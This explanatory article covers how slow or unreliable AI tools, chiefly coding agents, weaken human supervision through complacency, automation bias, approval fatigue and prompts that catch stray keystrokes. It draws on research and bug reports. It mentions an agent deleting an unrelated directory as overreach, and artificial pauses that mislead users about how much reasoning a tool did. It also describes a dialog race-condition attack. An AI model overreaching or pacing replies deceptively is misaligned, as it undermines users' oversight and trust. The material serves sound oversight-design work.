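# How Slow and Unreliable AI Tools Lead Users into Error and Complacency

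## What users of AI tools supervise and the errors they make

A person who hands work to an AI tool takes on the job of supervising it. The tool drafts text, searches or runs commands, and the person waits, decides whether to allow certain steps, and judges the results. Researchers in human factors, the field that examines how people and machines work together, have studied this kind of supervision for more than seventy years, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Many of their findings concern how long a machine takes and how often it is right, because both affect how closely people watch it.

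In an ordinary session with a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps by reading files, editing them and running commands, a developer might ask it to replace the software library that an online shop uses for handling dates. The reply starts to appear after two seconds and sets out a plan. The plan looks sensible, so she tells the agent to go ahead. It works for four minutes without needing her, and she opens her email. When she looks back, the agent has been waiting for ten minutes at an approval prompt, a request that she allow or deny an action before it runs. She allows the command. More prompts follow over the next quarter of an hour. Most are for harmless actions such as listing a folder, but one is for deleting a directory of old files. The agent finishes by reporting that it changed fourteen files and that all tests passed. She skims the changes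 and merges them into the shop's code.

She could have failed at several points. While waiting, she could have forgotten what she asked for or not noticed that the agent had stopped. At a prompt, she could have approved a command without reading it, or accidentally allowed the deletion when she pressed Enter to send an email. When judging the result, she could have assumed the code was correct because the tests passed, although no test covered orders placed just before midnight in another time zone. A defect in how the code handles those orders would be silent, meaning that no test or message reveals it, and a customer might be the first to find it.

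Unlike power station staff, who are hired and trained to supervise, the developer had to supervise only because she wanted her dates fixed. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from this double role. The user of an agent pursues her own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy, weighing the safety of each step and trying to foresee its consequences.

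### Latency and reliability

*Latency* is the time between a user's request and the system's response, and a single session contains several latencies. *Time to first token* is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first token (a word or part of a word) of a language model's reply. For the developer, it was two seconds. Total running time is the wait until the work is finished, which was about half an hour in her case. The agent may also have to wait for the user's answer. Here, it could not continue for ten minutes without her, so four minutes of work took fourteen. A user who looks away to do something useful during a wait may therefore lengthen it.

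A *micro-wait* is a wait for an agent, often a few minutes, that is too long to watch and too short to start other work.

*Reliability* is the share of a tool's outputs, actions or warnings that are correct. These shares can differ widely within one agent. Its code may be good while its actions go beyond what the user asked for, which is called *overreach*. For example, if a developer asks only for a new date library, deleting an unrelated directory is overreach. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a fifty-step task has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of containing no errors.

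An approval prompt works as a warning, whether or not its designers meant it as one, because it interrupts a person to signal that an action might matter. If an agent becomes safer and its prompts stay the same, those prompts become less reliable as warnings. Suppose that one in a hundred of the actions behind an agent's prompts would do harm. The actions are then 99% reliable, but the prompts are only 1% reliable as warnings, because the other 99 are *false alarms*, warnings when nothing is wrong. (A *miss* is the reverse, no warning when something is wrong.) If the agent becomes ten times safer, only one prompt in a thousand concerns a harmful action.

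### Complacency, bias and slips

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a test drive by Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. He grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. A low rate of checking is little evidence of complacency unless we also know how often the tool errs and how serious its errors are. For example, a user who ignores most of an agent's folder listings is not complacent if a wrong listing does no harm.

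*Automation bias* is following an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. For example, someone might paste a translation app's sentence into a letter without asking the native speaker at the next desk. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. In a *commission error*, a person acts wrongly by following the system's advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a one-way street past a no-entry sign.

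In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to report and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and pressed a button when a gauge moved into the red. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the experimenters told them that the aid could err but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

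The aid still helped overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. But on the 12 events where it did not work properly, students with the aid got about 5.6 right, compared with about 11.8 for those without it. The aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. The error rates should not be applied to professionals, because the participants were students with nothing at stake. The gap between what they said about the aid and how they used it is harder to dismiss.

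Complacency is checking too little, whether or not anything goes wrong. McNeill, for example, was also complacent on the stretches of road with no exits. Bias, by contrast, shows in a decision. The two overlap in omission errors, where a person does not look because the tool has given no signal. A commission error can also come from not looking, as when a person follows a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge. More checking would have prevented that error, but it would not have helped a person who read the gauge and believed the tool anyway.

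*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, which fits the developer and her email. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, count reduced vigilance as part of automation bias, so it is worth checking which of the two a study measured.

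Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This duty does not apply yet. An amendment of July 2026, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the EU laws listed in Annex I. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about instructions, awareness will do little on its own. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override and stop the system, which looks more useful.

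A person can also approve the wrong thing without trusting the tool. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (Norman, 1983) defines a *slip* as a case where the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. In a *mistake*, the intention itself is wrong. The developer makes a slip if she presses Enter for her email and approves the deletion instead, and a mistake if she reads the prompt and approves because she wrongly thinks the directory is obsolete. The agent's log records the same approval in both cases. A clearer explanation in the prompt might prevent the mistake but not the slip, because she pressed Enter before reading the prompt.

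### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that better tools can make the person's job harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are monitoring whether the automatic system works properly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

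Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. He also has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. His knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

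The operator also doesn't know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. And because he steps in when something has gone wrong, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective attention for long when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore give the job to an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log may not help, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. There is also a logical problem in asking the operator to check the computer's decisions, since the designers installed it because it decides better or faster than he does. He cannot follow its decisions in real time, so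 he can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the judgement that the designers thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Mitchell and colleagues think much of this applies to people who use AI tools. They cite observations of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Like Bainbridge's operator, these developers were judging whether the decisions looked acceptable. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes a similar shift in medicine from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and says that radiologists who rely on such a tool may slowly lose the ability to read scans without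 it.

Bainbridge's analysis does not fit software development perfectly, because her operator faced a process that would not wait. She granted that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A developer can usually leave the agent's changes unmerged until morning or restore the old version, although she cannot recover a deleted directory that had no backup or recall a sent email. A test may also check in a second what the agent took half an hour to write, so the developer's task is not strictly impossible. But each of these checks takes effort when nothing on the screen suggests that it is needed, and checks find problems less often as the agent improves. Of Bainbridge's ironies, the one about monitoring seems to apply to the developer most directly. The loss of skill is slower, and the evidence for it among users of agents is still early.

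Delay and unreliability lead to these errors by several routes. In order, they are:

1. Delays of a few seconds change how people work and how they judge an answer.
2. A late prompt catches a keystroke or click that the user meant for something else.
3. Waits of several minutes send people off to other work, and they come back without the thread.
4. A run of good results reduces checking.
5. Long monitoring lets rare errors through, both because detection falls as the watch goes on (the *vigilance decrement*) and because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *prevalence effect*).
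6. Frequent failures and false alarms teach people to dismiss warnings.
7. Repeated prompts lose their effect through *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something seen again and again. *Approval fatigue* is the resulting decline in attention as the number of prompts grows.
8. Delay and unreliability combine to change the cost of checking, since each new attempt with a slow tool means another wait.

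## How delays of a few seconds change work and judgement

Software designers usually work with three limits on response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate. If it takes up to about 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After about 10 seconds, their attention drifts. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen set out these limits in his 1993 book *Usability Engineering*. He writes on his website, UX Tigers, that he based them roughly on recommendations from 1968. Benson (2004) noted on a usability mailing list that the book also cites a 1991 paper by Card and colleagues.

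### What the thresholds rest on

Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, listed 17 kinds of response and estimated how quickly each should come. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, was writing about people who typed at a terminal and waited for a shared computer to answer. He thought a key press should register within 0.1 seconds and a routine request should get an answer within two seconds. A program could take 15 seconds or even a minute to load, because users would spend the time arranging their notes. He put the limit for turning to the next page at 1 second, in a passage that Saffron (2009) quotes in *Slow response-time is usabilitie's alcoholism*.

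Miller's main argument concerned short-term memory. Someone who looks up a phone number holds the name in mind while she searches, then holds the digits while she dials. The longer she holds them, the more likely she is to forget them, and distractions do more damage once she notices that she is waiting, which Miller thought happens after about two seconds. When she completes a step, she can forget its details, so a delay then does less harm. Miller called this sense of completion *closure*, and his general rule was that any delay of more than two seconds should come after it. He also drew on ordinary conversation, where a silence of more than four seconds becomes embarrassing.

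Miller expected efficiency to drop suddenly at certain delays. For some tasks, he suggested, a ten-second wait may be no better than a one-minute wait, because the user's attention has gone elsewhere in both cases. But he had no measurements of people at work to show where the drops occur. The laboratory data he cited were about how well people can tell two short intervals apart. He called his figures "the best calculated guesses" and asked for tests on skilled people doing real jobs.

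Some early tests measured patience. *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, Shneiderman's 1984 review, describes an experiment by C. M. Williams in which 24 people entered data for four hours a day over five days. Each person had a standard wait of 2, 4 or 8 seconds and could press a key to get the response at once. People pressed it on about 1% of trials with a 2-second wait, 17% with a 4-second wait and 83% with an 8-second wait. Two seconds was clearly tolerable for this work, but the key presses don't measure whether people worked better at that speed.

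The limits also depend on the task. Dabrowski and Munson (2011), in *40 years of searching for the best computer system response time*, separated control tasks from conversational ones. According to the summary by Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, control tasks such as dragging and scrolling need feedback within about 0.2 seconds, while conversational tasks, in which the user and computer exchange commands and answers, can tolerate modest pauses. Asking a chatbot a question is a conversational task, but scrolling through its answer is a control task.

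### Errors at short and long waits

Miller's memory argument implies that errors should rise as waits get longer. *System Response Time, Operator Productivity and Job Satisfaction* (Barber and Lucas, 1983) tested this on clerks who planned telephone circuits at a large utility in the American Midwest. Planning a circuit took a series of terminal entries to check that the offices and routes existed, find and reserve spare equipment, and record the details that field staff would work from. For four days, the researchers slowed 19 of the more than 100 terminals from about 6 seconds per response to 14, without telling the clerks or their supervisors. They took the waits, entries and errors from the system's logs, and counted any entry the system rejected as an error.

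Errors fell as waits grew to 12 seconds, then rose steeply. At a 4-second wait, a terminal in use for 200 minutes a day would produce 49 errors in 287 entries, or 17%. At 12 seconds it would produce 16 in 222, or 7%, and at 24 seconds 70 in 151, or 46%. These numbers come from equations that Barber and Lucas fitted to their data, and the error equation explains only about 38% of the variation. Much of the variation in waits probably came from ordinary differences between days and terminals, so something else that varied with them, such as how busy the office was, could explain part of the curve. Even so, the error rate was lowest at a 12-second wait, which is longer than the ten seconds after which attention is supposed to drift.

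Barber and Lucas thought that clerks double-checked their entries when waits were longer because a rejected entry meant correcting it and then waiting again. Suppose that a clerk gets one entry in ten wrong and that a check takes one second. She spends ten seconds checking for every error she catches, so checking saves time only if correcting a rejected entry and waiting again would take more than ten seconds. On a fast system it takes less, so she saves time by letting the computer find the mistake. They suggested that when waits exceeded 12 seconds, clerks lost their place or forgot codes they needed for the next entry. A referee offered a simpler explanation for the first part of the curve, that people match the machine's pace and work more carefully when it is slow. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

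The clerks were more accurate when the system was slower, but they completed fewer correct entries because they spent more of the day waiting. Entries without errors fell from 238 a day with a 4-second delay to 206 with a 12-second delay. The clerks were also less satisfied with the system when it was slow.

Laboratory work supports the finding that very short waits can raise errors. *Forty Years of Research on System Response Times* (Boucsein, 2009) reviews six experiments that Boucsein's group in Germany ran with 242 people. In most of them, people searched a line of random letters for a space with the same letter on both sides, and the next line appeared after a wait of between half a second and about eight seconds. With waits of two seconds or less, people made more errors and sped up even when nobody had asked them to, and in several of the experiments their blood pressure rose. With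 waits of around eight seconds, they made few errors but reported more unpleasant feelings and, in one experiment, more headaches. One experiment compared waits of 1, 5 and 9 seconds in 42 people who faced unpaid overtime if they were too slow or inaccurate. Errors were highest at 1 second, and headaches were more common at 9 seconds than at 5, so the experimenters judged 5 seconds best for that task.

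Boucsein's volunteers were mostly students with little experience of computers, and he thought the short waits may have rushed them. Experienced users may be harder to rush. Another team gave 45 professional typists waits of either a third of a second or 3 to 10 seconds over four days, and the difference had no effect on their physical signs of strain.

Other experiments found no effect on errors, or the opposite effect. Butler, whose work Shneiderman reviews, had six people do simple data entry with waits of 2 to 32 seconds, and their accuracy did not change. Hall, Rueb and Krause (2017), in *User Adaptability in Response to Computer System Delay*, gave 61 people eight tasks at four different delays and found roughly the same error rate throughout. In another experiment, 20 people pressed buttons to keep a moving display within a set range. They made about 19 errors with a 2-second delay,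 23 or 24 with 6 seconds, and between 21 and 22 with 10. Shneiderman concluded that each combination of user and task has its own best pace. That fits the results, but a designer would still have to measure the pace because the conclusion offers no way to predict it.

Text that appears quickly can also rush people. In a 1981 experiment by Bevan, also in Shneiderman's review, 24 people took a lesson on a screen that showed text at 10, 15 or 60 characters a second. They made the most errors at 60, which was faster than they normally read. In a second experiment, errors peaked at 18 characters a second and were lower at 480, where the screen filled in two or three seconds. Shneiderman suggested that people try to keep up with text that appears a little too fast, but may learn to read at their own speed when it all arrives at once. Some still felt rushed by the fastest display, although they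 knew they had no reason to be. Chatbots also show their replies piece by piece, often faster than people can read, so their users could feel the same pressure, though Bevan's results are too uneven to show how much it would affect them.

### When looking costs more and when acting costs more

People change their methods when a system slows down, and how they change depends on which step the delay makes harder. Gray and Fu (2004) studied how people choose between looking at information on the screen and relying on what they remember of it. They argue that people make this choice without deliberating and take whichever option needs the least effort, with glances, mouse movements and recall all counted on the same scale. One experiment varied the effort of getting at the information and of remembering it, and a second repeated one of the conditions while recording eye movements. People relied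 on their imperfect memory even when looking at the perfect information on the screen would have taken only slightly more effort, and even when relying on memory led to more errors.

Someone checking a chatbot's summary of a contract can see at a glance whether the notice period is 30 days or 60 if the contract is open beside the summary. If the contract takes three seconds to load, she may decide that she remembers the notice period. By Gray and Fu's account, she could do this just to avoid a small effort, without thinking about it, even if she is not lazy and does not trust the chatbot.

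Small delays can also reduce how much people explore. Tan and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with interactive charts in which an extra half-second on each action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations about it. Miller had predicted in 1968 that if answers came too slowly for a conversation, people would not ask many of their questions and would leave promising alternatives unexamined.

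People tend to plan more when the delay follows an action, such as submitting a guess or running a command. Shneiderman describes three experiments on this.

| Experiment | People and task | Average waits compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossberg and colleagues, 1976 | 4 experienced users solving computational problems, 48 tasks each | 1, 4, 16 and 64 seconds | At 64 seconds, fewer commands and longer gaps between them; total solution time unchanged |
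| Bergman and colleagues, 1981 | 105 psychology students working out a hidden rule by guessing | 0 and 10 seconds | 10.61 trials per problem with no wait, 9.19 to 9.47 with a wait |
| Weinberg, 1981 | 120 students answering questions in a chemistry lesson | 0.33 and 1.25 seconds | 11.11 errors at the shorter wait, 4.73 at the longer |

Grossberg's result is the most surprising, since people who waited up to a minute for an answer finished as quickly as people who waited a second. They thought during the waits and asked for less output. The experiment had only four people, so its result needs support, and the other two experiments give it some. Bergman found a small effect, while Weinberg found a large one from less than a second of extra delay.

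In the second part of Weinberg's experiment, the same students, with the same delays, had to keep a simulated distillation running within set limits. This time the longer delay hurt their performance. They broke the limits 35.04 times with the 1.25-second delay and 28.40 times with the shorter one. When they were answering questions, a wrong guess meant another wait, so they benefited from thinking first. The distillation drifted by itself, and keeping it within the limits took frequent small corrections, which the delay made slower and fewer.

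Delay can make people more careful with what they submit but less thorough in what they look at. An AI tool can produce both effects in one task. If every reply takes 20 seconds, a user has reason to write a fuller prompt so that she needs fewer replies. But if she checks a reply by asking the tool to show its source or run a test, each check takes another 20 seconds, and she may skip it.

The clerks' system also differed from a chatbot in that it rejected bad entries straight away, so careless work delayed them at once. A chatbot accepts a vague prompt and returns something plausible. If the user misses an unflagged error in the reply, she doesn't have to wait again, so a slow tool gives her little extra reason to check.

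### Ratings of fast and slow replies

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how a few seconds' wait affects people who use a language model. They analysed data from 240 American adults, recruited online, who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person worked with GPT-4o in a chat window, with the time to first token fixed at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second in every group. During the wait, people saw a pulsing cursor but no message about what the model was doing.

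Half of the groups did creation tasks, in which they wrote a slogan, suggested activities for distracted school students and filled in the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, in which they helped a colleague who struggled to focus at home, looked for gaps in a memo comparing a promotion with a new job, and improved a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Everyone did three tasks, could send as many prompts as they liked, and rated the replies once at the end.

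The wait made almost no difference to what people did. Those given creation tasks sent an average of 6.20 new prompts, and those given advice tasks sent 5.14. About 90% copied text from the chat at least once, and few edited a prompt or asked for a reply again. The logs showed no reliable effect of delay on any of these actions. This is a little surprising after the experiments on planning, where people made fewer attempts when each one took more time or effort, but five or six prompts over three tasks may leave little room to cut back. Twelve people did say they had changed their behaviour because of the delay, for instance by putting more into each prompt, and seven of them were in the 20-second group.

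Delay did change how people rated the replies, although the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, people rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, while the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. Delay had no reliable effect on the other five ratings (clarity, relevance, understanding, trust and whether the replies met expectations). It also did not affect how demanding or frustrating people said the work was.

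These are small differences between high scores, and delay accounts for about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness. Because the researchers tested seven ratings, one or two could have been significant by chance. The result for thoughtfulness (p = .007) roughly meets the stricter standard often applied to seven tests, but the result for usefulness (p = .028) does not. The researchers also dropped 63 people whose waits ran more than 20% over the intended time, which could have made the groups less comparable. The finding on thoughtfulness seems worth taking seriously, but the evidence that 9 seconds is an ideal wait for usefulness is much weaker.

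### Delay as a sign of quality

Participants' comments suggest why they rated slower replies as more thoughtful. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and commented on it, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Tan and colleagues connect this to the *effort heuristic*, a habit of judging something's quality by how much effort seems to have gone into it. They also cite earlier work on image generators, which found that when images took longer to render, people assumed the AI was thinking harder and sometimes rated identical images higher.

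The inference was wrong in this experiment, because the server called the model as soon as the user sent a prompt and then held the reply back until the assigned time had passed. Outside the laboratory the inference is sometimes right, because many AI products offer a slower mode that does more reasoning before it answers. But a busy server or a poor connection can produce the same wait, and the user often can't tell what caused it.

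People who take a delay as a sign of deliberation could check the answer less, because they think the tool has already weighed the details. For example, someone might read a slow answer about a tax deadline once and act on it, but look up the date if the same answer had appeared instantly. That would be complacency if the slow answer were no more reliable than the instant one.

It is plausible that people check replies less when they rate them more highly, but Tan and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because it did not measure error detection. The tasks had no planted mistakes and mostly no right answers, and the logs could not show whether anyone compared a reply with the facts. Two of the results count against the idea. People rated slower replies as more thoughtful without trusting them more, and some of the 9% who said they had adapted to the delay reported double-checking the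 output.

There is also evidence that delay can improve judgement. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received an algorithm's advice after a well-explained delay were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and relied less on advice they should not have followed. They also cite some of the same work as evidence that people may judge slower advice to be more accurate. Both findings can be true, because someone can think more highly of all the answers and still be better at telling the good from the bad.

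The difference may lie in what a person can do while she waits. If an algorithm is about to estimate the price of a house, she can use a few seconds to make her own estimate, then check whether the algorithm's is far off. If she is waiting for a slogan or a letter to a friend, she has no comparable answer to work out in advance. Only five people in Tan and colleagues' experiment, all with 9-second waits, described using the time for something productive, such as rereading the instructions or planning the next question. If this explanation is right, delay helps people judge an answer when they use the wait to form an expectation, and otherwise mainly affects how the answer looks to them.

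Delay can also lower opinions of a tool. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to virtual reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Delay made the experience worse, and people found it harder to bear beyond 4 seconds. The wait seemed shorter when the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. In Tan and colleagues' text chat experiment, about 14% of those who commented suspected a technical problem because of the wait. One who had waited 20 seconds for advice wrote that "the response time made me question if my internet cut off".

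These results are consistent if people judge a wait against how long they think the task should take. Nine seconds is quick for composing a page of text, so during a delay that long the computer can seem to be working. In conversation, silence becomes awkward well before 6.5 seconds, so a delay that long seems like a breakdown. Shneiderman noted in 1984 that users can also worry when a computer finishes much sooner than they expected. He described noughts and crosses players who, when the computer stopped responding, waited seven to nine times its usual response time before acting. In a similar test with the board game Othello, however, people waited about ten seconds whether the computer usually took three seconds or six, so recent experience is not the only thing that shapes expectations.

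Tan and colleagues suggest that people may stop treating fast replies as shallow once they are used to fast models. Their participants spent about 25 minutes on the study, which is too short to show whether the effect would last over weeks of use.

A company could raise its ratings by holding back replies that are ready. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately pace the tools' responses, but warn that an artificial pause can deceive users about how much reasoning the tool did. They recommend telling users about the delay or letting them control it. A pause that gives people time to think is a different proposal, and its value depends on whether they use the time to check.

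## Late prompts and inputs that reach the wrong target

A slow tool can also make a user do something she didn't intend. If she presses a key and nothing seems to happen, she may press it again. If the screen changes just as she presses a key, the key may do something else. These slips can happen even to a careful person who doesn't trust the tool at all.

### Commands sent twice

Suppose a man buying a train ticket clicks "Pay" and nothing changes for five seconds. He needs to click again if the site missed his click, but if the site is only slow, a second click may buy a second ticket. The screen looks the same in both cases. Similarly, an impatient user can send an email twice or start two agent runs, which may then edit the same files at once.

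Repeating a command, such as by pressing Enter twice, is often reasonable because busy software does lose input. Staff at the company behind the AI code editor Cursor confirmed, in reply to a 2026 report titled *Cursor CLI deletes typed content*, that the editor's command-line version can drop keys typed while it is busy.

An immediate acknowledgement removes most of the doubt, and the tool can send it before the result is ready. Miller's limit of 0.1 seconds, for example, applied to showing that a key press had registered. Charm's *Friday patch*, a release note for the coding agent Crush, lists a change that makes Crush's server answer each accepted prompt with HTTP 202, the code for a request that has been accepted but not finished. This helps the user only if the acknowledgement appears on the screen.

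Developers can also make a command *idempotent*, so that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Set the quantity to 1" is idempotent, but "add one to the basket" adds a second item when repeated. Payment systems commonly give each request its own number, and the server discards a second request with the same number. The server then has to store the numbers, and the designer has to make sure a customer who wants two tickets can still buy them. An agent's work is harder to make idempotent, because a language model may do the same task differently the second time.

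Idempotence does not help if the repeated key press reaches a different target. In *CMD+Enter confirms deletion instead of sending new message to the agent*, a Cursor user describes an agent that asked to delete some files. The user disagreed, typed a new task and pressed Cmd+Enter to send it. Nothing seemed to happen, so the user pressed it a few more times. The deletion dialog was still open off screen, and Cmd+Enter confirmed it, so the agent deleted the files. Staff confirmed the bug, and the user was able to restore the files.

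### Why the user cannot stop in time

That dialog was already open when the user started typing. A prompt can also open while the user is in the middle of a sentence and take the *focus*, so that it receives whatever they type next. People who use agents often type while they wait. Since April 2025, according to its changelog, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has let users press Enter to queue further messages while it works (Anthropic, 2026). Users may therefore be typing or pressing Enter when a prompt appears.

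A developer who types 60 words a minute, at the usual count of five characters to a word, presses a key every 200 milliseconds on average. If a prompt opens halfway between two keystrokes, events might run like this:

- **0 milliseconds:** The agent reaches a command that needs approval. The prompt opens and takes the focus.
- **100 milliseconds:** The developer presses the next key of her sentence. Her finger was already on its way, and the key press goes to the prompt.
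- **300 milliseconds:** She presses another key. Someone waiting for a light with a finger on a button takes roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to react, but she was not expecting anything and still has to recognise what has appeared.
- **500 milliseconds:** She presses a third key, and may only now be noticing the prompt.

The harm from a late prompt depends on which keys approve it. If Space approves it and the user is typing four-letter words, three keystrokes in a row will include a space three times out of five. If only Enter approves it, the user is at risk mainly when finishing a message.

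In a bug report from around 2002, *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, Jesse Ruderman, a volunteer on Mozilla's browsers, described testing whether he could stop clicking in time when a dialog appeared. He clicked repeatedly where Internet Explorer would show a "Yes" button for installing a toolbar, intending to stop if he noticed the dialog before accepting it. The toolbar was installed anyway, although he knew the dialog was coming. In a longer account on his website, he added that advanced users are the most exposed because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected.

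### Stray approvals in AI coding tools

SynapseAI's *VS Code*, an entry in a database of fixes for coding agents, summarises a bug report about Claude Code's extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. If a permission request appears while the user is typing a prompt, keyboard focus moves to the request, and pressing Enter, Space, 1 or 2 can approve the action. SynapseAI records no fix from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether current versions still have the fault. As a workaround, it suggests a script that automatically approves file edits and every shell command that does not contain "rm -rf" or "git push --force". The script prevents accidental approvals mostly by approving actions without asking the user. It would approve "rm -r", which also deletes a folder and its contents.

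Cursor's forum has a longer history of the problem. A user of a build from August 2025 wrote in *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code* that a request from the agent to check out files had appeared just as the user was about to send a message. Pressing Enter approved the request. Checking out a file can replace the working copy with a stored one, and the user lost work and had to recreate a file. The user added that an earlier version had fixed this bug, but it had come back.

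In builds from the following two weeks, the keyboard focus moved to whichever code file was open. Users in the thread *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command* ended up typing the rest of their sentences into their code. One had accidentally run commands several times. Others complained that they could no longer approve a command by pressing Enter. Staff expected version 1.6.3 to stop the focus from jumping to the code while still letting users approve commands with Enter.

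The conflict returned in later versions. Konkov reports in *CMD+ENTER confirms / approves instead of sends new message* that one press in Cursor 3.1 both approved a request and queued the message. *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog* describes a user of version 3.2 who pressed Enter to search the chat and approved a request instead. *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command* describes the reverse problem in the same version, where sending a message cancelled a command that the user wanted to run. Staff advised answering any open request before sending a message, or clicking the Send button.

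Claude Code has had related faults. *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes one that Anthropic fixed in August 2026. If a user pressed Shift+Tab while adding a comment to a permission prompt, Claude Code approved the edit and allowed all further edits for the rest of the session, when it should have closed the comment field. Ishikawa thought that people might press those keys without thinking, just to leave the field. The same release fixed a menu that chose the previously highlighted option if the user pressed an arrow key and then quickly pressed Enter.

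These reports, several of which staff confirmed, show that stray approvals happen and how, but not how often. The last three Cursor reports appear to come from one user, so the number of reports may overstate how many people are affected. But someone who accidentally approves a harmless command may never notice, and so never report it.

### The delay in browser dialogs

Browser makers dealt with this problem two decades earlier, because attackers could cause the slip on purpose. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes a web page that asks visitors to prove they are human by typing the word "only". When the visitor types "n", the page tries to install software, and the browser opens a dialog with "Yes" and "No" buttons. The final "y" then presses "Yes". Another version asks the visitor to double-click. The first click opens the dialog, and the second lands on "Yes".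 Ruderman found that the attack worked in Mozilla's browsers, Internet Explorer and Opera.

Mozilla's developers considered several defences. Opening the dialog at a random place on the screen would make a stray click less likely to hit the button, but would not stop stray keypresses. Adding a checkbox would force people to act twice, but Ruderman pointed out that an attacker could invent a game in which the player keeps pressing Tab and Space. The developers chose to disable the approval button for a short time after the dialog appeared. For extension installs, the delay was three seconds in Firefox and two in Mozilla's older browser suite. "Cancel" worked immediately, because refusing by accident would not install anything.

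Chrome has similar protection. The OK button on its extension install prompts stays inactive for half a second, according to *Initially disabled OK button for extension install prompts* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Chrome also ignores clicks and touches for a short period after a permission prompt appears. Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles* explains that nobody could have read the prompt between the two clicks of a double-click. The code in *input_event_activation_protector.cc*, Debian's copy of a Chrome file, also ignores the repeated signals from a key that someone was already holding down.

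The right length for the delay is partly guesswork. Ruderman thought the shortest safe delay would be tricky to find by experiment, because the test would need to slow people's reactions as much as an attacker could. Mozilla (2016) issued a security advisory because the delay on Firefox's download dialog was too short on Apple computers, so the second click of a double-click could still register. A year later, in the discussion of Swan's *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, a developer called the original two seconds "ridiculous", worried that half a second was too short, and preferred one second.

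A delay also has to run while the user can see the dialog. Ruderman had warned in his first report that a website could hide the dialog behind another window until the delay ran out, then close that window just before the user clicked. Firefox had this fault in 2017, and its developers fixed it by restarting the delay whenever the user returned to the window. According to the same discussion, someone had removed the delay from other permission prompts, apparently without asking why it was there. That mistake is easy to make because people don't notice the errors a delay prevents.

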